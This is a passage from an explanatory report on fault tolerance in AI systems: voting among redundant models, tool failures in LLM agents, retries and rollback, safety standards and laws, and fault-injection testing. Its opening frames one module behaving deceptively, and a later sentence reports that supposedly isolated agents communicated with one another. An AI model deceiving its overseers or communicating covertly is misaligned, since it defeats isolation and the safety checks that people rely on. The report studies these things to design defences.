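deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, start from the opposite assumption. They want a system to remain safe even if one of its models behaves deceptively, and therefore consider protocols for crash faults insufficient. In their proposal, 3*f* + 1 AI modules, preferably with different designs and training data, receive the same input and must agree before the system acts.

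Tolerating one faulty module requires four modules, three of which must support a decision. Any two groups of three share at least two modules, at most one of which is faulty. Two conflicting decisions therefore cannot both get enough support, because at least one non-faulty module would have to support both, and a non-faulty module supports only one.

A design needs 3*f* + 1 modules to tolerate *f* faulty ones if the modules exchange messages and reach agreement among themselves, because a faulty module can send "brake" to one module and "continue" to another. If a single trusted program instead collects one answer from each module, 2*f* + 1 are enough even when the faulty modules return arbitrary wrong answers, as long as the correct ones all give the same answer. The Six Sigma Agent uses such a central vote, so its number of participants is defensible, although the paper's reason for it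 is not. But nothing in this design masks a failure of the central program.

Free text also makes agreement harder, since honest modules may word the same answer differently and fail to reach a majority. deVadoss and Artzt suggest reducing outputs to a common set of commands, or letting one module propose an answer that the others check.

Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct decision, as one of their examples shows. Four of a car's five modules identify an object as a plastic bag, the fifth identifies it as a person, and the car drives on. This is the right outcome if the fifth module is wrong, but if the other four share an error, the protocol overrules the only correct module. They concede that the guarantee doesn't hold when modules fail in the same way, and that modules with the same flawed objective could agree on a bad decision. The proposal includes no experiment measuring how often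 either would happen.

It also assumes that modules can influence each other only through the vote. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another, so designers have to verify isolation as well as specify it.

### What happens when tools fail

Even an agent that makes no mistakes depends on tools that other people maintain. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when those tools fail. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common interface between language models and tools. The researchers placed a program between the model and its tools that could replace a tool's answer with an error message, alter it, delay it or withhold it.

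To choose a realistic mix of faults, they classified 57,240 discussions from 1,774 public MCP software projects. Explicit error messages made up 71% of the mix, silently wrong or unusable content 19%, and delays and missing answers 10%. In 91% of cases, the fault was permanent, meaning it would recur until somebody repaired the tool.

The experiment ran each combination of two models, three kinds of agent software, 25 tasks and three conditions (no injector, an inactive injector and an active one) three times. The injector was active in 450 of the 1,350 runs. Another language model scored the results.

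With faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, but the agents still finished over 90% of their runs. Counting crashes and timeouts would therefore have missed most of the damage, which was much worse answers from runs that finished.

The drop varied a lot by task. It was 97% for a task that needed live data about computer games, but only 19% for unit conversion, which a model can often do from memory. In one unit-conversion run, the agent calculated every conversion without using the tool and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. Working from memory is harmless when converting kilometres to miles, but it could produce wrong answers about today's air fares. Part of the drop was probably unavoidable, because when the only source of live data is permanently broken, the best an agent can do is report the failure.

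The 120-billion-parameter model had no measurable advantage over the 20-billion-parameter model. Under faults, it kept no larger share of its fault-free score and finished 91.1% of its runs, compared with 95.6% for the smaller model. About half of that gap was already present without faults. The uncertainty is too wide to rule out a modest benefit or harm from size, and the comparison covers only one model family.

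The agent software may matter more:

| Agent software | Runs finished under faults | Faults per run | Typical response to a failed tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 95–97% | 2.3 | Stops using tools and answers |
| MCP-Bench planner | 91–95% | 8.6 | Makes a new plan with another tool |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 88–95% | 1.8 | Stops using tools and answers |

LangChain also lost the fewest points, but Iannillo and colleagues call the differences only suggestive. The planner encountered far more faults because it called tools more often, so the experiment can't fully separate how well it handled faults from how many it encountered.

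### Retrying and undoing actions

The simplest response to a failed tool call is to retry it. If a temporary fault affects 10% of calls independently, three attempts reduce the failure rate to 0.1%. If the fault is permanent, retries only waste time. Temporary and intermittent faults accounted for 9 of the 1,905 faults in the tool experiment, so it provides almost no evidence about when retries work. Public bug reports also over-represent persistent faults, which are easier to reproduce, so retries are probably more useful in daily operation than this mix suggests.

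A retry can also do harm. Suppose the trip agent sends a payment request to the bank and receives no reply. The bank may never have received the request, or it may have made the payment but its reply never arrived. In the second case, the agent would pay twice if it retried.

Engineers keep retries from repeating an effect by using idempotent actions, which have the same effect whether they happen once or several times. Setting a pressure limit to 10 bar is idempotent, but raising it by 1 bar is not. A payment becomes idempotent if the request carries a unique number and the bank ignores later requests with the same number. In an agent, ordinary software should create and store this number. If the language model rewrites the request for each attempt, it may change the number or the amount, and the bank will treat the second request as a new payment. For the same reason, voting has to come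 before the action. Three models can each propose a payment, but only one program should send it.

*The Six Sigma Agent* requires idempotent tool actions and saves its results after each step, so it can resume from the last completed step after a crash. But saving doesn't correct wrong results, and later steps receive the winner of each vote as a verified fact even when the majority was wrong.

If an error is discovered later, the system can roll back to a saved state, as long as it controls everything that changed. The saved state has to include the model's own text as well as the files and programs, as it does in Belayer.

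Rollback can't undo a sent email or a payment. These require compensation, a second action that offsets the first, such as a refund, a cancellation or a correction. Designers can specify a compensating action for each step in advance. For example, if an agent booking a trip reserves a flight and then finds no hotel, it cancels the flight. Compensation rarely restores the original situation completely, because the airline may charge a fee and the traveller may already have read the wrong itinerary. It therefore makes sense to put reversible steps first and to pay only when everything else is in place.

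These techniques come from databases and distributed systems, where programs normally repeat a request exactly. The experiments above don't show how well the techniques work with agents, because the puzzle's moves had no outside effects and Iannillo and colleagues leave remedies to future research.

Not acting can be easier than undoing an action. In *Distributed Agent System*, Yu, Chen and Li (2026) propose training agents to refuse a task, ask for clarification or pass it to a more capable agent when they are unsure. For messages between agents, they recommend a semi-formal language with parts that a program can check. A program could then reject a hotel request that lacks a date, but it would still accept one with the wrong date. The paper reports no results.

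### Checking each action in advance

Bad actions are easier to catch beforehand in industrial plants, because engineers can often simulate their effects. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses language models to recover from faults in a process plant. Conventional software detects and identifies the fault. One model call then chooses the state the plant should move to, and another chooses which pumps and valves to switch on. A simulator applies the proposal to a copy of the plant, and fixed rules check the result against safety limits. If the proposal fails, the model receives the reason and tries again. If no proposal passes in time, a conventional safety system takes over.

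The researchers tested this on a simulated mixing plant with four tanks, with ten runs for each of five faults:

| Fault | GPT-4.1-mini: successful runs | GPT-4o-mini: successful runs | GPT-4o-mini: share of rejected runs it corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump failure | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Degraded pump | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 44% |
| Clogging | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Faulty sensor | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 33% |
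| Leak | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% |

GPT-4.1-mini never needed a correction. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 41 of its 50 runs, or 82%. The paper reports a total of 51 of 60 for this model, which must include ten runs outside the five faults, probably the fault-free trials. Even 50 successes in 50 runs would be compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6%.

GPT-4o-mini never left out a pump or valve that the plan required, but when a pump was degraded, 71 of the model's 184 activations were unnecessary. It kept switching on the main pump even though the plan had ruled it out. Repeating the request often failed because the model made the same mistake. Vyas and colleagues suggest offering the model only the devices that the chosen plan permits, which would make this error impossible.

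When a recovery fails, the safety system can still take over to prevent an accident, but this interrupts the plant's operation. The success rates therefore measure how often the plant can keep running more than how safe it is, because safety depends mainly on the checks and the fallback.

The same group compares two kinds of check in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026). A symbolic check confirms that the named devices exist and that the plant can move to the proposed state. It takes almost no time, so the model can make many attempts. But it would accept a temperature that the plant can't reach because its cooling is already at the maximum. A simulation would reveal this, but it takes longer, so the model gets fewer attempts.

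The tutorial advises against using a language model when fixed rules already cover the faults or when the plant must react within milliseconds. In the mixing plant, recovery with GPT-4.1-mini took 33 seconds on average. That delay may be acceptable for a slow batch process, but the relief valve on a pressure tank has to open without waiting for a model.

The simulator also has to contain the right fault. In these experiments, the models received the correct diagnosis. If the monitoring software reports a clogged pipe when the pipe is leaking, the simulator tests the proposed action against the wrong fault and may approve one that makes the leak worse. The trip agent's designers lack even an imperfect simulator. Their software can check a payment against a spending limit before sending it, but it can't calculate whether the traveller meant Portland, Oregon, or Portland, Maine.

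## What do standards and laws require?

The designers of the trip agent, the mixing plant and the robotaxis chose their own checks and fallbacks. A standard can restrict that choice. For example, the table in IEC 61508 limits the integrity level a structure can support, even when its calculated failure rate is very low. Most rules for machine learning instead let designers choose the structure, but require a development process or evidence about the finished product.

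### The EU AI Act asks for resilience

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 places strict duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring and policing, and safety components of products that already need outside approval. The pressure tank's learned controller would probably count as a safety component of pressure equipment.

The main provision on fault tolerance is Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act. It requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise inside the system or in its surroundings. Providers, the companies that develop such systems, must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. They may achieve robustness through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans".

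Resilience is compulsory, but redundancy is only one way to achieve it. The article sets no fault model or numerical target, so a provider has to work out how much resilience is "possible". *Recital 75*, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes a fail-safe plan as a mechanism for safely interrupting operation after an anomaly or when the system operates outside set boundaries.

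Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, try to reconcile the law's terms with those of machine-learning research. The Act refers to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" but does not define "error" or "fault", which engineers use for different steps on the way to a failure.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, gave providers more time to comply with the Act. As The National Law Review reported that month, it moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for products such as the tank.

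### How the Spanish supervisor fills in the article

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, gives more detail in its non-binding guide *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025). The guide's two worked examples are a system that helps police detect false crime reports and one that ranks employees for promotion.

The guide comes closest to prescribing a structure in its advice on alarms. When robustness is compromised, the system should alert the people responsible, and it should shut down automatically if nobody responds within a time considered safe. This is a monitor with two fallbacks in sequence. AESIA doesn't specify how the system would detect the problem. Shutting down also isn't always safe, as the stranded robotaxis showed.

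For redundancy, AESIA recommends automatic copies of data and models, recovery tools and backups at a second location. In the police example, several data centres run the system so that a breakdown at one doesn't interrupt the service. This protects against crashes, but if every data centre runs the same model, they will all label the same genuine reports as false, an error AESIA considers especially serious. The example addresses this danger mainly through testing, in which engineers randomly change 5% of the words in a report and check that the system's response stays uniform.

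The promotion example contains better fault-tolerant design. Some employees' records may be incomplete because data failed to arrive from another system. The software alerts staff to employees whose records contain less information than average, and produces an alternative ranking that estimates what is missing. The example thus specifies a fault, a way to detect it and a degraded output to use in the meantime. AESIA gives no figure for how many incomplete records the check should catch, and the check would miss a record that contains wrong information but an average amount of it.

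### The missing standard on robustness

The Act relies on harmonised standards for technical detail. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them at the Commission's request, and a provider who follows one can be legally presumed to have met the corresponding requirements. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists robustness among the subjects these standards should cover. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures aimed at having the key standards ready by the fourth quarter of 2026.

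The work on robustness has since had to restart under a new number. AESIA refers readers to prEN 18229-2, a draft on accuracy and robustness. The comment period for that draft closed on 6 January 2026, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), the Serbian standards institute's entry for it. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg, listed the same number under the title "Transparency" and included no part on robustness.

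DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists a project for a separate robustness standard, EN 18229-5, and another for accuracy, both opened by the German standards institute on 4 August 2026. In August, the robustness entry contained no draft, so a provider designing a system for December 2027 can't yet look up what the European standard will require. The renumbering also caused confusion. In November, DIN still listed part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", above an abstract about transparency.

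### Functional safety: a classification and a menu

Engineers of safety equipment have a more technical document, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. It is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements. It was needed because the mature functional-safety standards don't cover AI, and some explicitly forbid its use.

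TR 5469 suggests classifying each use of AI by its role in the safety system. Applied to the pressure tank, the levels look like this:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Belongs to the safety system and can make decisions automatically | A network decides when to open the relief valve |
| A2 | Belongs to the safety system but cannot make its decisions | A network helps diagnose worn sensors |
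| B1, B2 | Helps only during development, with (B1) or without (B2) automated decisions | A coding agent helps write the valve's program |
| C | Stands outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A network controls the heating, which affects how often the pressure rises |
| D | Stands outside the safety function and cannot affect it | A network on an isolated computer forecasts energy costs |

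A second scale divides the technology into three classes. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards. In class II, those standards are not enough, but additional methods can provide the necessary properties. In class III, no known methods are sufficient. The level and the class together indicate how much risk a design carries.

The classification can influence how a system is structured. A designer worried about using a learned valve controller at level A1 could control the valve with a fixed limit of 10 bar and use the network only to control the heating, at level C. This makes the safety case much easier, but it defeats the purpose of the network if the network was installed to catch dangers that a fixed limit misses.

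TR 5469 also has a chapter on architecture. It covers detection mechanisms that trigger a switch to another component, supervision functions that keep a system within safe limits, and redundancy with diverse models. These correspond to the monitors, Simplex designs and votes that researchers have tested. The report covers redundancy and diversity in about one of its 73 pages. It has no equivalent of the IEC table, in which a designer could look up, for example, that a network with a certain monitor may support SIL 1 and that SIL 2 needs a second channel.

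Its successor, TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can contain requirements. Part 1 is meant to set out those requirements, part 2 to give guidance and part 3 to give examples. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for part 2 includes architectures in its scope and says that AI and functional-safety experts are writing the series together. The comment period for the committee draft of part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC, and Portail Qualité still listed the whole series as under development in July. The series could eventually supply the missing rules for structure, but designers can't rely on it yet.

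### Road vehicles: arguments instead of blueprints

Car makers use ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for weaknesses in functions that work as built. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both to learned models. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a provisional document that ISO can issue before a full standard is ready.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers development from safety requirements through data, training and testing to monitoring on the road. Much as in Burton's causal model, the development team looks for insufficiencies in the trained model and for conditions that trigger them. The team can choose measures such as redundant components and run-time monitors, but it has to argue, with evidence, that its choice reduces the risk enough. For the detector that misses people in reflective strips, one team might add training images and another a radar, since ISO/PAS 8800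 prescribes neither.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, was first published in April 2020. It requires a company to write a safety case, which is an assurance case arguing that the product is safe, and to have independent assessors examine it. The standard lists many topics that the case must address, including redundancy, degraded operation and fault detection. The company can declare some topics irrelevant if it justifies doing so.

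These lists help companies notice what they have overlooked. A robotaxi company that had never considered what its cars do when a sensor fails would find that question in them. But UL 4600 does not prescribe particular technologies or set pass marks for safety, so the company decides how good its answer has to be and the assessors decide whether they believe it.

### Aviation: limits on what a model may do

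Aviation regulators restrict where an aircraft maker may use a learned model. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains its expectations in a concept paper, which it updated in March 2024 to cover systems that work in a team with people as well as those that only assist them. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer compare the concept paper with the approach of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). All three work for aerospace manufacturers, so they see the rules as applicants do.

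EASA's central concept is learning assurance, a set of planned steps that give confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model generalises well enough. Learning assurance is mainly fault removal, one of the four means of dependability.

Conventional aviation software follows a V-shaped process, down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA adds a second V for data, training and model verification, which makes a W. The addition is necessary partly because test coverage, a common measure of how much of a program the tests have exercised, is uninformative for neural networks. Every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

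In its concept paper, EASA asks for independent test data, measurable bounds on how well a model generalises, and records that connect each version of the model with its data. It expects additional safety measures if engineers can't fully understand a model's internal logic. Run-time monitors are among the methods it is exploring.

EASA's clearest restriction on machine learning depends on how serious a failure would be. Aviation components are developed to levels of rigour that run from A, for those whose failure could be catastrophic, down through B, C and D. EASA initially accepts no learned components at levels A or B. Elsewhere, it accepts only models trained on labelled examples before they enter service. A model doesn't get a lower level just because it is a small part of a larger system.

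The concept paper is guidance, but EASA is preparing rules under task RMT.0742. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* presents a research project on representative data, generalisation and robustness that will support the rulemaking.

The FAA has preferred to start with individual projects. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, to replace an algorithm that needs much more computation. The company described the network's design, operating conditions, training and test results, and the FAA agreed on a way to show compliance. The function is at level D because the pilot always decides. In effect, the pilot is the fallback, so the case gives little guidance for a system in which nobody has time to check the output.

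### ED-324, and the dispute over process

Both regulators are taking part in work on a joint standard, which the European aviation standards body EUROCAE calls ED-324 and its American partner SAE calls ARP6983. Their committee dates from 2019. An earlier EUROCAE page gave 31 December 2025 as the target for publication. In August 2025, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a new target of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the standard as a draft, due on 31 December 2026. Three supporting reports, including one on use cases, are due in June 2027.

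According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first version covers only levels C and D, because the committee hasn't agreed on guidance for A and B. It describes how to manage data, train and verify a model, and show that the model performs on the aircraft's computers as it did in training. The safety assessment of the whole aircraft system stays largely the same, so existing aviation standards still govern decisions about redundancy. Their methods assume that engineers can specify and trace how components behave.

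The FAA objects that the draft emphasises the development process over evaluating the finished model. It wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics and show that the deployed system meets them. The characteristics are precision, behaviour inside and outside the intended conditions, expected error, confidence, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and completeness of the data.

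The objection is reasonable, since a careful process can still produce a bad model. But the six characteristics all describe the model, so an applicant could document all six for a pedestrian detector without showing what the vehicle does when the detector misses someone.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published a method for building an assurance case for a learned component in 2021. It is called AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems, and Bezzecchi and colleagues name it as one of the influences on ED-324. Its six stages each produce evidence and a part of the argument. For the pedestrian detector, they would work roughly as follows:

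1. **Scoping.** The team starts from a safety requirement for the whole car, such as stopping before it hits a pedestrian. It describes the roads, speeds and weather in which the car will operate and determines what the detector has to contribute.
2. **Safety requirements.** The team translates that contribution into measurable requirements. One might limit the share of people within 40 metres that the detector misses. Another might demand the same performance across a stated range of lighting, postures and clothing.
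3. **Data management.** The team specifies data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough for these requirements. It then collects separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification, and justifies any gaps.
4. **Model learning.** Developers train candidate models, compare them on the internal test data and record the reasons for their choices.
5. **Verification.** Engineers check the chosen model against the safety requirements with data that the developers have not used. They may add mathematical proofs for properties that allow them.
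6. **Deployment.** The team integrates the model into the car and tests it there. It also has to plan for wrong outputs and for situations in which the assumptions from the first stage no longer hold.

The stages form a loop. If the detector fails verification on people wearing reflective strips, the team may have to collect more images, or return to the second stage because the requirements set there didn't cover such clothing. An assessor can follow the finished argument from the car's safety requirement down to a particular data set and look for the weakest step.

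AMLAS would make the team more likely to find the problem with the strips before anyone got hurt, but only if someone thought of unusual clothing. It addresses fault tolerance mainly in its last stage. By then the team knows from testing which errors remain, which helps it choose a monitor. But AMLAS doesn't specify how many sensors must agree, what share of errors a monitor must catch or when a fallback must take over.

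### The documents compared

| Document | Status in 2026 | Scope | Redundancy, monitoring and fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(4) | Law; duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | High-risk AI systems in the EU | Requires resilience; names redundancy, backup and fail-safe plans as options |
| AESIA's guide | Published, not binding | Providers and users of high-risk systems | Recommends alerts, automatic shutdown, backups and several sites |
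| EN 18229-5 | DIN project since August; no draft in its August entry | Robustness under the AI Act | Not yet known |
| TR 5469 | Published in 2024, informative only | AI in and around safety functions | Describes switching, supervision and diverse redundancy as possible measures |
| TS 22440 | Under development; comments on the draft of part 3 closed in April | Same field as TR 5469 | Guidance is to include architectures |
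| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024 | AI in road vehicles | Offers architectural measures; the developer chooses and justifies them |
| UL 4600 | In use; first edition 2020 | Autonomous products, mainly vehicles | The safety case must address them; no fixed design |
| EASA's concept paper | Guidance; second issue 2024, rules in preparation | AI that assists or works with people in aviation | Expects extra safety measures where a model remains opaque; no learned components at levels A and B |
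| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft in October; target 31 December | Learned components in aviation at levels C and D | Leaves system structure largely to existing standards |
| AMLAS | Published in 2021, voluntary | Learned components of autonomous systems | Asks the team to plan for wrong outputs; no fixed design |

### Should the rules prescribe an architecture?

There is a good case for not prescribing a structure while the field is immature. The FAA's strategy is to begin with narrow, less critical functions and refine its methods as evidence accumulates. A fixed rule could easily be wrong. For example, under a required majority vote among three networks, the German traffic-sign system would have recognised fewer signs correctly than its best network did alone. Applications also differ in what they can fall back on and in how much harm a false alarm does. Finally, a committee that needs seven years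 to produce its first standard is unlikely to keep a list of approved designs up to date.

The drawback is that every developer has to design the architecture from scratch and every assessor has to judge it without a reference. Two companies could use the same detector under the same standard, one with an independent radar check and the other with a confidence threshold, and both could present a coherent argument. A large manufacturer may have specialists who can tell which design is better, but Article 15's statement that redundancy "may" help gives a small company little guidance.

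*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) finds the planned European standards too general, even though it accepts that robustness depends on the use, the data and the model. When the Commission requested the standards, it recognised that providers need at least a range of technical options to choose from, but the standards are not yet that detailed. The paper proposes several layers of standards, with general requirements leading to specific ones for particular contexts. A standard for pedestrian detection could then name suitable monitors and tests without imposing them on software that ranks employees.

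Evidence-based rules also require evidence that is hard to get for rare failures. The IEC table guards against underestimated failure rates, which are a greater danger with learned models. It doesn't specify which controller to buy or how to build its diagnostics, so designers keep a lot of freedom.

EASA's exclusion of levels A and B works in a similar way. It keeps learned models out of the most critical functions however convincing an applicant's test results are, and EASA can relax it as assurance methods improve. But it doesn't specify how to structure less critical functions, so the designer of a level C function still has to decide whether one model is enough or whether to add a monitor, a second sensor or a conventional program that can take over.

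## How can fault tolerance be tested and measured?

A designer considering a monitor needs to know how many errors it would catch. Waiting for errors to occur naturally could take years, so engineers cause them through fault injection. An injection experiment measures how a system responds to a fault, but not how often the system will fail in use. Testing can measure that failure rate only down to a certain limit.

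### A fault-injection experiment, step by step

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, tested how flipped bits in a GPU affect the output of language models. They worked as follows:

1. They chose a fault model of one to eight flipped bits per run, each in a value used by a GPU instruction.
2. They ran the model without faults and recorded the instructions that the GPU executed.
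3. In each test run, a program picked instructions and bits at random, flipped the bits during execution, and confirmed that it had injected every fault exactly once.
4. They compared the output with the fault-free output and sorted the runs into three groups. The fault had no effect (masked), changed the output without a warning (silent data corruption) or ended the program with an error.

They repeated this 4,000 times for each of six small models, and abnormal results became more common as faults per run increased. They counted even a one-token difference as silent data corruption, whether or not it changed the meaning. The experiment therefore measures errors, and a designer still has to decide which would be failures.

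The level at which faults enter the system also affects a test's accuracy and speed. Simulating a GPU's internal circuits is the most accurate method, but it can be orders of magnitude slower than running a real GPU, and manufacturers don't publish the details of their latest chips. Changing a network's weights or internal values directly is fast, and *GoldenTransformer* (Howard, 2025) offers a tool that does this for language models. But this method mainly produces wrong numbers, whereas a fault in a GPU instruction can also crash the program. Chai and colleagues injected faults into instructions as a compromise between the two methods.

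A team can measure a monitor by adding it to a fault-injection experiment. Suppose, as an invented example, that 3,000 of 4,000 injected faults have no effect, 200 crash the program and 800 change the output. If the monitor flags 720 of the 800 wrong outputs, its detection coverage is 90%. If the team instead counted every fault as a success unless it caused an unflagged wrong output, it would report 98%. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the team states which faults the percentage is based on.

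The other 80 faults, 2% of the total, lead to wrong outputs that nobody notices. If field records show one fault of the kind tested per 1,000 hours, the system will produce an unnoticed wrong output about once every 50,000 hours. The experiment provides the 2%, but the fault rate has to come from real operation.

A small experiment can also miss rare but severe effects. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model, with about three in every 10,000 bits of its weights flipped at random. Most trials left the model close to normal, but in 26 (5.2%) its ability to predict text collapsed. Running only 20 trials would have given a 34% chance of seeing no collapse. The researchers traced some of the collapses to individual bits that could each cause a collapse when flipped alone.

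### What engineers can inject

Bit flips are only one kind of fault. Yu and colleagues, in *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024, revised January 2026), list tools for many others. The pedestrian detector could be tested with these:

| Fault | Tool | Example for the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Bit flips | NVBitFI, which Chai and colleagues extended | A flipped bit changes a value while the network processes an image |
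| Corrupted data | JENGA | Noise or missing values in the sensor data |
| Mutated code | DeepCrime | A different loss function or a lower learning rate during training |
| Failed services | ChaosBlade | A crashed computer or a delayed network connection |
| Shifted inputs | MOA | A gradual change in the mix of people on the street |

DeepCrime is a mutation-testing tool, meaning it plants faults to check whether a team's tests detect them. Its 24 kinds of fault include wrong labels and missing training data. A team could use the same idea to remove all images of people in reflective strips, retrain the detector and run the usual acceptance tests. If the damaged detector passes, a detector whose developers never collected such images would have passed too. The team needs to train several copies of the detector both with and without the images, because training runs differ even when no fault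 is planted.

How much a fault-tolerance test shows also depends on what it checks after the failure. NVIDIA's *fault tolerance testing*, a guide for software that runs language models, gives an example with two workers. The test sends a request for up to 1,000 tokens, kills the worker that is generating the answer, and checks that the request still succeeds. Any answer with at least one token passes, so the test shows that the service survives the crash but would not detect a garbled or shortened answer.

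### The faults that tools leave out

The survey by Yu and colleagues compares the failures that researchers have reported with the faults that tools can simulate. Its revised version covers 142 studies. The counts below come from the comparison in the 2024 version:

| Layer | Types of failure | Types without a tool | Examples without a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service: the application that users reach | 9 | 2 | Defective code, wrong configuration |
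| Model: the network and its training | 10 | 0 | None |
| Framework: libraries such as PyTorch | 6 | 4 | Misused functions, poor performance |
| Toolkit: software that connects the libraries to the chips | 11 | 5 | Failed communication between GPUs |
| Platform: software that shares out the machines | 11 | 6 | Competition for GPUs, memory leaks |
| Infrastructure: chips, networks and machines | 10 | 4 | Exhausted GPU memory, failed network ports |

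Of the 57 types, 21 have no tool. Wrong configuration has no tool at three of the six layers. No listed tool simulates a GPU running out of memory, although the survey cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which this caused 65% of the failures specific to deep learning.

Network faults are another large gap. *SHIFT* (2025) cites production data from Alibaba in which network problems account for 15.8% of all failures. The listed tools can delay or drop data, but none simulates a failed port in the high-speed networks that connect GPUs, or a fault in NCCL, the library many GPUs use to exchange data.

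The comparison overstates some gaps, because an engineer can mistype a setting or fill a GPU's memory without a special tool. It also overstates how well the model layer is covered, because a fault type counts as covered if some tool can produce one version of it, however unrealistic. Data quality, for example, counts as covered because tools can add noise or change labels.

The survey also criticises tools because they usually inject one fault at a single layer and imitate hardware faults in ways that may not match the physical ones. Some newer experiments are more realistic. Chai and colleagues can inject several faults per run, and the experiment on failing agent tools used a mix of faults taken from public bug discussions.

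### Collecting real bugs

Engineers can avoid unrealistic faults by reusing real ones. In *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems*, Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues (2022) built defect4ML, a benchmark of 100 bugs reported by developers, 62 on GitHub and 38 on Stack Overflow. Each bug comes with the data and software versions needed to reproduce it. They warned that testing tools evaluated on artificial bugs may have weaknesses that such bugs don't reveal.

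The researchers could reproduce only about 5.3% of the real bugs they reviewed from GitHub and 3.3% of those from Stack Overflow. One difficulty is that the underlying libraries change quickly. According to a study they cite, about 26% of TensorFlow's operations changed between versions 1.10 and 2.0. Only 13.3% of the GitHub bugs in the benchmark came from programs whose own tests could confirm the repair.

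The 100 bugs are probably not typical, since a crash with a clear error message is easier to reproduce than a slight loss of accuracy. The benchmark also leaves out bugs in training data and in the libraries themselves, so a testing tool could score well on it and still miss a badly labelled training set.

A later study, *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* (Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2023), supports testing the learned component and the software around it together. It examined 386 reported issues from 40 open-source systems. Nearly half of the real bugs affected the machine-learning components, and these took more work to fix than the others. A test that planted faults only in the learned component, or only in the surrounding software, would miss about half of such bugs.

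### Why a million tests are not enough

Fault injection can't show how often a system will fail in use, because testers choose which faults to inject. To measure the failure rate, a team has to run the system on inputs like those it will meet in use and count the failures.

Suppose the system fails on each input with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest *p* that is still plausible after a perfect test, one sets this chance to 5%:

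(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

To claim with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is at most one in a million, a team needs about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the team needs about 4.7 million in total.

The same rule applies to hours of operation. Showing that a system meets the limit for the lowest integrity level of IEC 61508, one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, takes 300,000 hours without such a failure, or 34 years for a single system. The rule also gives the 300 million hours estimated for SIL 4.

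Two papers from 1993 made the limits of testing well known for conventional software. In one of them, Butler and Finelli argued that testing cannot establish the failure rates required of life-critical software in any practical amount of time. Running redundant versions of the software doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can test thoroughly enough to establish whether the versions fail independently.

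Littlewood and Strigini showed how little a good record proves by itself. Suppose an assessor has no prior opinion about the failure rate *λ* and treats all values as equally likely. After *t* hours without a failure, the probability that the system survives another *t* hours is

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> *t* e<sup>−*λt*</sup> · e<sup>−*λt*</sup> d*λ* = 1/2

where the first factor, *t* e<sup>−*λt*</sup>, describes what the assessor now believes about *λ*, and the second is the chance of surviving the next *t* hours at that rate. A year without failure thus justifies only an even bet on the next year.

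The trials are harder to obtain for learned models. At 30 images a second, a car's camera records three million images in 28 hours, but consecutive images show almost the same scene. If each scene lasts ten seconds, the test contains only 10,000 separate scenes, and the bound is 3 in 10,000. The scenes must also be representative, because even a billion images without reflective strips would not reveal the detector's weakness.

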